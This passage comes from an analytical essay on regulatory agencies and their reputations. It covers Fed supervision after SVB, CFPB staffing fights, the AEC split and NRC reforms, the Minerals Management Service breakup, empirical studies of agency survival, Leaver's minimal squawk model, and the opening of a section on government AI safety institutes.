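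Starling agreed with Barr that supervisors had been too slow, concluding that they knew or should have known about SVB's main weaknesses by March 2022. But it rejected his claim that the 2018 changes or orders from Quarles had caused the delay. It blamed unclear lines of authority and a "culture of risk aversion", in which staff thought it safer to do nothing unless they were certain. Senator Elizabeth Warren called the review an attempt to "rewrite history", and had earlier objected to Starling's connections with Quarles, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026).

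The two reviews conflict less than their sponsors' politics suggest. Staff interviewed for Barr's review described pressure to meet a higher burden of proof before criticizing a bank, which could have caused the hesitation that Starling found. Quarles left the post in October 2021, before the problems became most obvious, but examiners' habits could have outlasted him. If the hesitation began well before 2018, Bowman's explanation is stronger. Outsiders cannot judge this well without Starling's full evidence.

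Risk aversion made the Fed lenient, the opposite of the effect Miller described at the FDA. A new drug needs approval before it can be sold, but a bank already has permission to operate, so a supervisor who waits for certainty leaves it alone. Fear of making a mistake can therefore make a regulator strict or lenient, depending on what happens when it does nothing.

Bowman used SVB's failure to justify reorganizing bank supervision, which twelve regional Fed banks had carried out under policies set in Washington. The Standard's *Fed plans to overhaul bank supervision responsibilities, Bowman says* describes her plan for five regions whose leaders would be more accountable to Washington. She said committees had given examiners "plausible deniability". Staff also began sending monthly reports of unresolved concerns directly to senior officials. EconoTimes' *Fed's Bowman details bank supervision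 overhaul after SVB failure* (2026) reports that she was still citing SVB in testimony published on 30 November.

Bowman was shrinking supervision at the same time. Finance News Network's *Federal Reserve to Shrink Supervision Division* reports a plan to cut the Washington division from nearly 500 authorized positions to about 350 by the end of 2026. She also planned to consider raising the asset levels at which banks face stricter rules. She had begun these changes before Starling's findings came out, so the review cannot have been her original reason for them.

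Bowman argued in *Modernizing Supervision And Regulation* that examiners should concentrate on serious financial risks instead of subjective or political matters. SVB's failure partly supports her argument, because its fatal problems were bond losses and unstable deposits. But Mint's *How Trump's ally at the Fed is remaking bank oversight* reports that supervisors sidelined some examiners after banks complained to Bowman. Daniel Tarullo, a former Fed governor, warned that staff would learn that "people who push a little bit harder on the banks" get reprimanded. If he is right, examiners will have even more reason to wait until they are certain before acting.

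### The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB, to which Congress had moved the Fed's consumer protection work, also came under attack. Donald Trump had promised to abolish it, and in February 2025 its acting director, Russell Vought, planned to cut its staff by 90 percent. A union sued, and Judge Amy Berman Jackson blocked the layoffs. In March 2026 the administration proposed a smaller cut, from 1,174 employees to 556. An appeals court refused to let the smaller cut begin and sent the case back to Jackson, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Court declines to consider request to cut CFPB workforce* (2026).

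The administration also tried to stop the bureau's funding. Congress had funded the bureau through the Fed so that it would not depend on annual votes. Justice Department lawyers adopted a new interpretation that greatly reduced the Fed money available. Jackson rejected it in December 2025, writing that the only real change was the administration's "determination to eliminate an agency created by Congress" (Sneed, 2025, *Judge rebuffs Trump administration's latest attempt to shut down consumer protection watchdog*). A California judge ruled against the same interpretation in March 2026, according to *A Win for Consumers* (2026), a statement from NCRC, one of the groups that had sued.

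In July 2025 Congress nearly halved the limit on what the bureau could draw from the Fed, but the courts protected the bureau because a statute required it to exist and do certain work. In July 2026 the bureau and the union agreed to pause the layoff case until the Senate had decided on a new director, with the injunction still in force, according to National Law Review's *Court Pauses Litigation Over CFPB Workforce Reduction Plan* (2026). The banking committee approved the nominee, Capital One executive Brian Johnson, by 13 votes to 11 in September over Democrats' objections that he was too close to the industry, as Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026) reports.

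The bureau kept its staff but did not stay active. From July 2025 to June 2026, it started one public enforcement action and closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations, according to its own figures in National Law Review's *CFPB's Latest Semiannual Report Highlights a Dramatic Shift* (2026). Its leaders said they were concentrating on people with measurable losses. A court can stop an administration from dismissing employees much more easily than it can make managers open cases.

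Some of the bureau's work has moved to private lawyers without new legislation. Ballard Spahr's *The CFPB Has Retreated* (2026) describes them preparing to bring cases that the bureau had abandoned. The law firm expects this activity to grow following Democrats' November 2026 victories in both chambers of Congress, and thinks the bureau could regain its former position after the presidential inauguration in January 2029.

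## Nuclear and offshore drilling regulators after accidents

When Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision, it gave the agency's work to existing regulators. In nuclear power and offshore drilling, politicians instead split up a single agency because they thought its duties conflicted. Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974, and the Interior Department broke up the Minerals Management Service (MMS) after an oil spill in 2010. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which inherited the AEC's safety work, remained intact after a reactor accident in 1979, but since 2025 it has lost much of its freedom to decide how cautious to be.

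### Why Congress divided the Atomic Energy Commission

The AEC both promoted civilian nuclear power and regulated its safety. It put the promotional and regulatory staff under separate managers in 1961 and moved them to separate locations in 1963, but the same commissioners still governed both.

The two duties conflicted most clearly over emergency cooling. Reactor fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so if a pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, backup systems have to flood the core before it melts. In 1966 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts, pushed the AEC to study whether a molten core could break through a reactor's containment building. According to the NRC's official history, the AEC nonetheless took money from such safety research and spent it on the fast breeder reactor, a new design that AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg called "a priority national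 goal".

In small experiments in 1970 and 1971, about 90 percent of the emergency cooling water ran out through the same break as the original coolant. The test core was only 9 inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor, so the results proved little about real plants. But the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) tried to keep them from the public and even from the congressional committee that oversaw it. It then issued interim rules for emergency cooling, hoping to settle the matter before it delayed any licences. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, attacked the rules, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts. The AEC had to hold 135 days of public hearings, which exposed the disagreements among its experts.

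The AEC also turned down wider powers. In the late 1960s, members of Congress and state officials wanted it to regulate the warm water that power plants discharged into rivers, which could harm fish. The AEC replied that the law let it regulate only radiation, and federal courts agreed. But it then opposed bills that would have given it the authority, unless they imposed the same requirements on coal and oil plants. Respect for the law can't explain that opposition. Officials feared that cooling equipment would make nuclear power less competitive. This is what the capture account would predict, although the AEC was protecting an industry that Congress had told it to promote.

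Congress eventually gave the AEC authority over the warm water discharged by nuclear plants, under a law that also applied to most coal and oil plants. In 1971 a federal appeals court required the AEC to conduct broader environmental reviews, ruling that its narrow reading of a new environmental law "makes a mockery of the Act". The AEC's remit therefore grew mainly because of outside pressure.

James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg that year, accepted the ruling and told the industry not to expect the AEC to fight its battles. He could not restore public trust, and in 1973 the commission itself asked for a legal separation of its two jobs. The Arab oil embargo then gave President Nixon a different reason to want a new agency, which he hoped would license reactors faster. Critics could therefore support the same reform as Nixon, even though they expected it to make regulation stricter.

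The Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974 gave the AEC's safety work to the NRC and its development work to an agency that became part of the Department of Energy in 1977 (Wellock and Boyle 2025, *Atomic Fission*). No public disaster had forced the change. Congress split the AEC after several audiences stopped believing it put safety first, which supports Carpenter's theory, though the embargo better explains the timing.

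### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and cooling water poured out. The control panel did not make this clear, and the operators reduced the emergency cooling to a trickle. About half the core melted. Joseph Hendrie, chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), then worried that a hydrogen bubble in the reactor might explode. About 144,000 people left the area over five days, before NRC staff worked out that the reactor contained too little oxygen for an explosion.

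The containment building held, and fewer than 20 curies of radioactive iodine escaped, out of 66 million in the reactor. Studies of the surrounding population over two decades found no increase in cancer that researchers could attribute to the accident.

Three Mile Island was a near miss in terms of its measured effects on health, but it was still a visible failure for the NRC, whose experts had considered such a severe accident almost impossible. They had concentrated on breaks in large pipes and paid little attention to small faults that operators might make worse. Similar malfunctions had already occurred at other plants, but nobody had collected the reports and warned the rest.

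President Carter appointed a commission under the mathematician John Kemeny. The commission concluded that the NRC could not ensure acceptable safety with its existing organization, staff and attitudes, and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single administrator. Carter kept the commissioners but strengthened the chairman's powers. The NRC also survived efforts to dismantle it in the early 1980s, according to Wellock and Boyle. One likely reason is that the obvious substitute, the Department of Energy, had inherited the job of promoting nuclear power, which Congress had just separated from safety regulation.

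### Deeper regulation of the same plants

The NRC stopped granting operating licences for almost a year after the accident. It introduced stricter training and tests for operators, set up an office to study malfunctions, and decided to station at least two inspectors at every plant. By the early 1980s, its staff were spending twice as many hours checking how plants performed. The NRC was still adding requirements in 1991, when it made maintenance programs compulsory despite the industry's objections. It had estimated that poor maintenance caused more than 35 percent of the abnormal events it had reported to Congress over ten years.

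Almost all of this was deeper regulation of plants the NRC already licensed. The NRC could impose most of the new requirements under existing law, so it had little need to ask Congress for more authority. It also could not easily blame the accident on a lack of powers, the kind of explanation bank regulators later gave.

Emergency planning came closest to widening the NRC's remit. Under pressure from Congress, the NRC required each plant's owner to work with local police and fire departments on plans to evacuate everyone within ten miles. But the NRC could not make state governments take part. New York refused to help plan for the Shoreham plant on Long Island, and the owner eventually agreed not to operate it. Massachusetts refused to help plan for Seabrook, just across the border in New Hampshire.

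In 1988 the NRC decided that it would assess a plant owner's own emergency plan when a state refused to cooperate, and would assume that officials would help in a real emergency. It then licensed Seabrook, even though Massachusetts's refusal to cooperate had given it an easy excuse not to. This suggests that the commissioners cared about more than avoiding blame.

### What the new requirements cost

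The Yankee Rowe nuclear plant in Massachusetts cost about $39 million, and its owners got an operating licence in 1960, four years after applying to build it. The Seabrook plant cost more than $6 billion, and its owners got theirs in 1990, 17 years after applying. Per unit of generating capacity, Seabrook cost about 23 times as much as Yankee Rowe, or very roughly five times as much after adjusting for general inflation.

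The comparison shows how much harder it had become to build a reactor, but it can't isolate the effect of the rules issued after Three Mile Island. Seabrook was larger and more complicated, and it faced lawsuits and demonstrations. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) describes other pressures that began before the accident. Environmentalists campaigned against reactors, consumer advocates challenged their economics before state utility commissions, and local politicians built careers on opposing them.

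Utilities placed their last orders for new reactors in 1978, the year before the accident, so the new rules can't have caused the initial drop in orders. They may have discouraged later orders and raised the cost of plants already under construction. The emergency planning rule clearly contributed to the delay at Seabrook, though Massachusetts was at least as responsible. Elsewhere the NRC was less of an obstacle, granting full-power licences to more than 40 reactors in the nine years after August 1980.

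### Did the commission care more about blame than energy?

In 1994 the consulting firm Towers Perrin wrote a report for the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, that called the NRC's practices a "serious threat to America's nuclear energy resource". The report said the agency failed to distinguish important safety problems from trivial ones and was pricing nuclear power out of the market. Such complaints stem from an asymmetry like the one Henry Miller described at the FDA. The public would blame the NRC for a meltdown, but hardly anyone would blame it for the pollution from a coal plant that ran because nobody had built a reactor.

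Devanney, who blogs in favour of nuclear power, argues that the law lets the NRC demand almost anything. He particularly dislikes the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), because an engineer can never know when a design has met it.

Some of the NRC's decisions support the critics. In 1990 it proposed to exempt from regulation materials that would expose a person to no more than 1 millirem of radiation a year, one-hundredth of its new limit for the public. People at public meetings called for the commissioners to resign or face criminal charges, and the NRC shelved the proposal. In 1997 the commissioners required a spray system inside the containment building of a new Westinghouse reactor, even though calculations indicated that the design was safe enough without it.

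The NRC's response to the Millstone plant in Connecticut is harder to interpret. In 1996 a Time magazine cover story featured employees who had objected to how the plant handled its fuel. An NRC task force found that the practice mattered little for safety, but the commissioners required a vote of their own before any of the three reactors could restart. By then investigators had found hundreds of other deficiencies, so the decision may not have been just a reaction to bad publicity.

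Defenders of the NRC's caution can point out that in the 1980s its estimates of the chance of a core melting could be ten times too high or too low. The agency dealt with this uncertainty by requiring layers of backup equipment, and at Three Mile Island the last layer, the containment building, worked after the others had failed.

Other critics thought the NRC was too lenient. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2008), an NRC task force made 49 recommendations after a near-accident in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, 46 of which were about enforcing existing rules better. Both criticisms can be right, because an agency that adds rules after each embarrassment but enforces them badly can raise the industry's costs without making plants very safe.

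NRC officials accepted part of the industry's case. Ivan Selin, who chaired the commission from 1992 to 1995, said it had contributed to rising costs and should look for requirements that cost more than they were worth. In 1995 the commission adopted a policy of relying more on risk estimates. Still, in July 2011, four months after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, an NRC task force called for sweeping regulatory changes while admitting that much of the information about the accident was missing or unreliable, according to ANS Nuclear Cafe's *Is the NRC on target with its call to redefine nuclear safety?* (2011).

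### The ADVANCE Act and the 2025 executive order

Congress started pushing for faster licensing before Donald Trump returned to office. In 2019 it told the NRC to develop new ways of licensing advanced reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 reduced licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology, as Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) explains. The act also made the NRC rewrite its mission statement to say that it would regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit nuclear power or its benefits. Fifty years after separating safety regulation from promotion, Congress had told the safety agency to consider energy supply again, but not to promote the industry.

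President Trump's order of May 2025 went much further. It required the NRC to decide on reactor licences within 18 months, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. The NRC also had to propose revised regulations within nine months and finish them within 18, according to Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)*. The order told the NRC to reconsider ALARA and the assumption that any dose of radiation raises the risk of cancer. The White House said the order would not remove any commissioners, but Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, the following month.

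By late 2026 the NRC had changed many of its rules. In March it approved Part 53, an optional set of rules for advanced reactors that relies more on risk calculations. *Navigating Nuclear* (Campbell, 2026) notes that the final version dropped the term ALARA. In May the NRC shortened environmental reviews by reaching general conclusions on 100 of 119 issues. Qualifying applicants can cite these conclusions instead of doing their own analysis, and *NRC’s Generic Environmental Impact Statement Streamlines Environmental Review for New Nuclear Projects* (National Law Review, 2026) sets out the conditions.

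In October the NRC finished its first major reactor rule under the order. Companies can now support their applications with test data from reactors built for the Energy and Defense departments, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. The Union of Concerned Scientists was among the sceptics, and some opponents feared the rule would bypass civilian oversight. The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently.

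In November the NRC set strict deadlines for hearings in which outsiders challenge a licence but dropped a proposal to restrict representation by non-lawyers, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). It also moved to limit the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, which had pressed the AEC to study meltdowns in 1966. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that the committee would no longer carry out its three-yearly review of the NRC's safety research and would lose its right to recommend new rules and get a reply within 90 days. The change will take effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December.

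Some of these changes were under way before the order. Part 53 grew out of an effort Congress began in 2019, and a separate April 2026 rule ending environmental assessments for many routine decisions followed a July 2024 proposal. The order made the NRC move faster in the same direction and gave it less choice about how far to go.

The NRC was also losing staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May 2026 that it had lost its "most experienced folks" and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The White House proposed cutting nearly 200 more positions. In July, Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues concluded in *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation* that the reforms were making the NRC more efficient, but warned that badly targeted changes could damage its independence and public confidence in it. They recommended expanding the NRC's staff.

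### The Minerals Management Service

The Interior Department created the Minerals Management Service (MMS) in 1982. The agency sold companies the right to drill for oil and gas in federal waters, regulated the safety of their drilling and collected the government's share of the revenue. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico while working on a BP well. The well released about 4.9 million barrels of oil. A month after the explosion, Interior Secretary Ken Salazar announced that he would divide the agency because it had "three distinct and conflicting missions", as The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011) reports. By October 2011 separate offices handled revenue, leasing and safety.

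Critics had plenty of evidence against the MMS. The Denver Post's *Tracking down Minerals Management Service’s dysfunctional history of drilling oversight* (2010) reports that a consultant had warned six years earlier that the device meant to stop blowouts might not work in deep water, and the agency had required no changes. The department's inspector general had also found that employees accepted gifts, and sometimes sex and drugs, from oil companies. Salazar plausibly argued that the agency was lax because it also sold drilling rights and collected money from production, which gave it reasons not to slow production down.

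The political scientist Christopher Carrigan questioned this explanation in his dissertation, *Structured to Fail?* (2012), which Carpenter supervised. He compared how well a broad set of federal agencies met their goals and found that regulators with other major duties did perform worse. But he argued that separating the duties could make things worse in some cases, because the work often overlaps. Officials collecting royalties, for example, need to know how much oil a platform has produced, and safety inspectors already visit the platforms. Carrigan (2017) developed the argument in a book with the same title.

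He also argued that an agency can keep conflicting duties apart without splitting up. At the MMS, for example, the revenue staff worked mainly in Colorado and most of the offshore staff in the Gulf region. He thought politicians and the public could push an agency towards one goal whatever its structure. The Middlebury College blog post *Why Agencies Fail*, discussing the BP well, similarly argues that the MMS sped up permits because members of Congress from the Gulf region expected it to. If so, a separate safety agency would have faced the same pressure.

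Carrigan shows that conflicting duties are not enough to explain the failure, but his evidence doesn't rule out that they contributed. The AEC had also separated its staff, yet its commissioners still took money from safety research to pay for the breeder reactor. Separating staff does little good if the same leaders set their priorities. The case for splitting the AEC is stronger than for the MMS because the AEC's records show its leaders sacrificing one duty for the other.

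### When vigilance becomes a political liability

A stricter MMS would probably have angered Gulf politicians before 2010 and received little credit for any spill it prevented. After the spill, the agency's actual leniency became indefensible within weeks. The NRC, by contrast, could easily defend strict rules after 1979, but the longer the country went without another serious accident, the easier it became to argue that the rules were excessive. A good safety record can't settle that argument, since it might mean that the rules work or that they are stricter than necessary.

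The NRC kept its freedom of action despite industry complaints until politicians wanted new reactors. In 1994 utilities were not ordering reactors, so the commission's caution delayed little that politicians urgently wanted, and it could make modest changes at its own pace. By 2025 the White House wanted new reactors for military bases and AI data centres. Joseph Dominguez, who runs the largest American operator of nuclear plants, stood with Trump as he signed the order and complained that companies were "answering silly questions".

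Trump also had another way to get reactors approved, which Nixon lacked in 1974. A companion order let the Energy and Defense departments authorize reactors on federal land for national security purposes, without a direct role for the NRC.

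## What studies of many agencies find

Scholars tend to write about agencies like the FDA and the Fed because these agencies are unusually powerful or have failed spectacularly. A theory that fits them might not fit ordinary agencies, so it needs testing on larger samples. Few researchers have tested Carpenter's central claim this way. In 2021 Edgar Bustos reviewed 53 articles on the outcomes of organizational reputation. Boon, Wynen and colleagues (2024) point out in *A reputational perspective on structural reforms* that only three of those articles considered autonomy and only two considered bureaucratic power.

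### How researchers measure reputation

Surveys are the most direct way to find out what an audience thinks of an agency, and researchers have designed questionnaires around Carpenter's four parts of reputation. People may not separate the parts as neatly as he does. Boon and colleagues cite an analysis in which the negatively worded questions clustered together, whichever part they covered. This suggests that some people like or dislike an agency as a whole, although the wording might have caused the pattern. Surveys also can't recover what legislators thought decades ago, so many researchers use written records instead.

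The political scientist Luca Bellodi built the broadest of these measures from 40 years of speeches in Congress and the British Parliament, according to Bocconi University. It covers 465 American and British agencies. Bellodi used word embeddings, a technique that estimates how likely words are to occur in similar contexts. An agency scores well if legislators tend to mention it near words associated with competence and efficiency. The measure captures the damage to the reputation of Britain's Home Office from the Windrush scandal, in which officials had treated legal residents from the Caribbean as illegal immigrants. It also shows a steady 30-year decline in the reputation of the US Environmental Protection Agency.

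Legislators' speeches reflect party politics as well as opinions of an agency's work. Bellodi found that members of the governing party praised agencies more than opposition members did, especially agencies under close government control. The Environmental Protection Agency's decline in reputation score may therefore partly reflect growing hostility to environmental regulation rather than doubts about the agency's competence. A single score also hides differences between an agency's audiences, such as the FDA's patients and drug companies.

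Researchers can use newspapers to study another audience. Boon and colleagues trained a language model on 4,916 hand-coded passages to recognize when an article credited or blamed an agency for something. The model scored about 86 percent on a standard measure of accuracy. But it records only tone, so an article calling an agency slow counts the same as one calling it corrupt.

### Whether reputation brings authority

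Researchers need to measure autonomy as well as reputation. Autonomy in Carpenter's sense is hard to observe in one agency and harder still across hundreds. Caughey et al. complain that scholars have measured managerial, financial and structural autonomy in ways that are often impossible to compare, so their findings together show little.

In *Discreet Power through Reputation*, Deruelle studies how the European Union's disease-control agency gained power over 20 years. He argues that researchers have concentrated on how regulators build credibility and have not identified precisely how credibility turns into power. The evidence for the step in Carpenter's chain where politicians defer to a respected agency therefore still comes mainly from histories like those of Pinchot and the FDA.

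### Restructuring and abolition

There is more evidence on whether reputation protects an agency from reorganization or abolition. In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) began by observing that agencies seldom make the news, and that the news is usually bad when they do. In their model, politicians use these rare failures to judge whether an agency they created is worth keeping. Abolition is expensive and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned enough to decide.

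An example with invented numbers shows why an agency's record matters. Suppose politicians think there is a 20 percent chance that a new agency is badly run. A badly run agency has a visible failure every 4 years on average, and a well-run one every 20 years. If the agency fails almost immediately, the chance that it is badly run rises to 56 percent. If it fails after five quiet years, the chance rises to only 32 percent, because the quiet years had already made bad management seem less likely.

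Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on American federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997. They found that the risk of abolition was highest five years after an agency began work. This fits the idea that politicians learn from an agency's record, but contradicts an older theory that agencies are in most danger at the start and become steadily safer as they gain allies. However, Carpenter and Lewis did not use a measure of reputation in this test, and new agencies may also be safe at first because the politicians who created them are still in office.

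One of their examples shows that expansion can endanger an agency. In 1995 a newly Republican Congress abolished the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology. Republicans said they were saving money, but many also resented the office's move into subjects outside its original charter, such as health care. The previous Democratic majority had overlooked this expansion.

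Money and legal design also affect whether agencies survive, though not in the same way everywhere. Carpenter and Lewis found that American agencies were less likely to be closed when the deficit was high, perhaps because closing an agency costs money at first. In Britain, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) found that heavily indebted governments and right-wing governments were more likely to close agencies, but a change of governing party made no difference by itself. Agencies that governments had set up to make their regulatory commitments credible were less likely to be closed. The Conservatives' abolition of the FSA soon after they took office was therefore not typical of what happens when the governing party changes.

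The largest study to measure reputation directly, *Reputation Management and Administrative Reorganization* (Chen, Christensen and Ma, 2022), examined about 495,000 People's Daily articles from 1949 to 2019 on 449 Chinese central agencies. Agencies that received more coverage were less likely to disappear. According to *A good media reputation can save your job* (2022), only a reputation for following proper procedures consistently reduced the risk. A technical reputation helped only slightly, during mass reorganizations. This fits poorly with the view that scientific skill gives an agency its power. However, the People's Daily is the Communist Party's newspaper, so favourable coverage may show that an agency already had the leadership's support.

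Boon and colleagues studied a much smaller sample of agencies, but one covered by a freer press. They compared newspaper coverage of 14 agencies in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, with those agencies' reorganizations between 2000 and 2015. Neither the total amount of coverage nor the share of positive coverage had a detectable effect on the likelihood of reorganization. But that likelihood rose with the share of an agency's recent coverage that was negative, up to about 11 percent, then fell close to zero by 20 percent.

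Boon and colleagues suggest that people get used to some agencies being unpopular. Few people like a tax office, but most accept that it has to exist. Politicians may also find it useful to keep an agency that attracts blame they would otherwise receive.

The curve is weaker evidence than it looks. The study had 132 yearly observations, and agencies were reorganized in only 14 percent of them, or about 18 cases. One agency's coverage was 35 percent negative over the period, while no other agency's exceeded 15 percent, so the falling part of the curve may depend heavily on that one agency. The study also counted taking on new tasks and absorbing other bodies as reorganization, so its results don't show whether agencies with bad press were gaining duties or losing them.

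### How agencies respond to criticism

Reputation affects which criticisms agencies answer. In one study that Boon and colleagues cite, Israel's banking supervisor decided whether to respond to press articles partly based on how strong its reputation was on the issue. When critics attacked the European Food Safety Authority over glyphosate, its director accused them of "an orchestrated campaign" to discredit its scientific process, Rimkutė recounts. She also reports that EU agencies have gradually begun to talk about more than their technical expertise, although most of their communication is still about their expertise and performance.

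Criticism can also change how an agency works internally. In *Facing political criticism, government agencies often become more bureaucratic* (2023), Boon, Wynen and Verhoest compared what members of Congress said about 34 federal organizations between 1998 and 2010 with changes inside those organizations. Organizations that faced more negative or more erratic criticism tended to centralize decisions, formalize procedures and give employees less freedom. Sudden bursts of criticism mattered as well as its overall level, perhaps because an agency can adapt to constant hostility. Part of this link may exist because rigid agencies attract more criticism.

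A bad reputation is also hard to lose. Another study cited in the Flemish research found that agencies with more negative coverage attracted more criticism in later years. A good record protected agencies from criticism only at levels they rarely reached. Officials may therefore have more to gain from avoiding criticism than from earning praise.

### Leaver's minimal squawk model

Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, showed how avoiding criticism can make a regulator too lenient. In her model, an official who regulates a company's prices can be tough and try to cut the price, or be generous and leave it alone. Toughness is right if the company's costs have fallen and wrong if they have risen. The company knows its costs, but the official has only imperfect information about them, and abler officials have better information. The official wants to make the right decision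 but also wants future employers or professional peers to think well of her.

The company always prefers a generous decision, so it threatens to complain publicly, or "squawk", if a tough decision turns out to be wrong. It keeps quiet about generous decisions, even mistaken ones. Outsiders therefore learn whether a tough decision was right but not whether a generous one was.

Suppose half of all officials are able and have correct information 90 percent of the time, while the others have it 60 percent of the time (these values are again invented). If they all act on their information, outsiders will put the chance that an official is able at 60 percent after a correct tough decision, 20 percent after a mistaken one, and still 50 percent after a generous decision.

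A less able official who is tough can therefore expect an average reputation of 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 20, or 44 percent. She would do better to be generous and stay at 50 percent. An able official who is tough can expect 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20, or 56 percent, so she has no reason to avoid tough decisions.

Less able officials still care about being right. When their information favours toughness, acting on it raises their chance of a correct decision from 40 to 60 percent. In this example, they start ignoring that information only if they value outsiders being certain of their ability more than about 3.3 times as much as making a correct decision. Even then they are sometimes tough, because if only able officials were ever tough, outsiders would take toughness as proof of ability, and less able officials would want to imitate it.

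If critics expose only mistaken generosity, the bias reverses and less able officials become too strict, which resembles Henry Miller's complaint about the FDA. If critics expose every mistake or none, Leaver's model predicts no bias. A concern for reputation can therefore strengthen or weaken regulation, depending on which mistakes the public hears about.

Leaver tested the model on state commissions that regulated electricity prices in the United States, using data on 99 companies in 39 states from 1982 to 1990. She used the length of commissioners' terms to represent their concern for reputation, reasoning that those on short terms must think sooner about their next job. The model predicts that commissioners on longer terms will start more price reviews when companies' costs are falling. She also considered a version of capture in which companies bribe commissioners. In that case, longer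 terms should lead to fewer reviews, because companies have more time to build corrupt relationships.

The results favoured her model. Lengthening commissioners' terms from five to six years raised the predicted chance of a review in a given year by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was about 12 points where costs had fallen most and zero where they had risen most. Between 1982 and 1990, the drop in reviews was also 26 percentage points larger in states that cut commissioners' terms than in states that kept long terms, but only five states had changed their terms and the result was weakly significant.

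Leaver's data did not consistently record whether a company or a commission had requested a review. Companies request reviews to raise prices, so more reviews might have meant weaker regulation. But each extra year in commissioners' terms was associated with household prices about 0.07 cents lower per kilowatt-hour, which suggests that commissions were using reviews to hold prices down. Leaver estimated that this saved the average household about $20 a year. That looks too high, because it is based on a household using about 31,000 kilowatt-hours a year. At a more typical 10,000, the saving would be about $7.

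Commissioners on longer terms may have learned to do the job better. Leaver replies that reviews dropped soon after states shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. This makes learning a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out. Her results are also stronger evidence against bribery than against subtler kinds of capture, such as officials coming to share the industry's point of view. Still, they suggest that short terms, which governments often use to prevent corruption, can make regulators more anxious to avoid complaints from companies.

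### Whether agencies defend their turf

Large studies provide little evidence on whether agencies usually seek new duties or avoid them. Maor studied only claims that the FDA made. Refusals are harder to count because an agency that doesn't want a duty may never have to say so publicly.

The European Union should be a good place to study turf, since its agencies often depend on national authorities that do similar work. Under Carpenter's theory, a national authority has a reason to hold back information or expertise, because sharing it may make the authority easier to replace. Rimkutė cites research that uses reputation to explain why cooperation between European and national authorities is uneven. But governments also have legal and political reasons to limit what they share, and Wilson's account of turf would predict uneven cooperation too.

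European agencies sometimes avoid new roles. During the glyphosate dispute, officials at the European Food Safety Authority went beyond their ordinary duties to defend its existing role against political attacks, but its director insisted that representing the public's values was a job for politicians. By declining to judge those values, the agency protected its claim to be a neutral scientific adviser.

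### Why these findings are hard to interpret

Surviving agencies leave more speeches, articles and archives than agencies that politicians abolish early, so most samples contain too many survivors. The Flemish researchers excluded abolitions and chose agencies that received enough press coverage to measure. If the agencies with the worst reputations had already disappeared, the remaining ones would make unpopular agencies look safer than they are. Carpenter and Lewis reduced this problem by following agencies from their creation, including those that Congress or the president later abolished.

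A correlation between reputation and power would also not show which came first. *The Structural Origins of Bureaucratic Reputation* (Bellodi, 2020) examines how American agencies' reputations in Congress changed when their structure changed. Its preliminary findings suggest that agencies with more independence and wider powers were more likely to gain good reputations, even when they and Congress were ideologically far apart. This is consistent with Carpenter's account, in which power improves reputation as well as the reverse. But it means that powerful agencies could have better reputations on average even if reputation had never helped any of them gain power.

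Disasters make the problem worse because they can both lower people's opinion of a regulator and increase their demand for regulation. If Congress then strengthens the regulator, the greater demand may have outweighed the damage to its reputation. Boon and colleagues acknowledge a similar difficulty in Flanders, where a scandal could have caused both the bad press and the reorganization that followed. Researchers can partly avoid this by comparing regulators that faced the same disaster but received different amounts of blame, as the Fed, the SEC and the Office of Thrift Supervision did after 2008. But few disasters involve enough regulators for such a comparison, and the regulators usually also differ in their duties and political allies.

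## Government bodies for AI safety, 2023–2026

The main government bodies for frontier AI safety date from 2023 and 2024. The United States and Britain each created an institute to test AI models, and the European Union created an office to enforce its AI Act. None of the three has had time to build a reputation like the FDA's, and neither institute can order a company to do anything. In 2026 the White House, rather than the US institute, made the country's most important decisions about AI models.

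### Three bodies with different powers

The Biden administration announced the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops technical standards but does not enforce them. Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024. That August OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release, though no law required it.

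In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that people had used national security as an excuse for censorship and regulation. CAISI kept the job of testing models for threats to national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, so a later secretary could presumably rename or close it just as easily.

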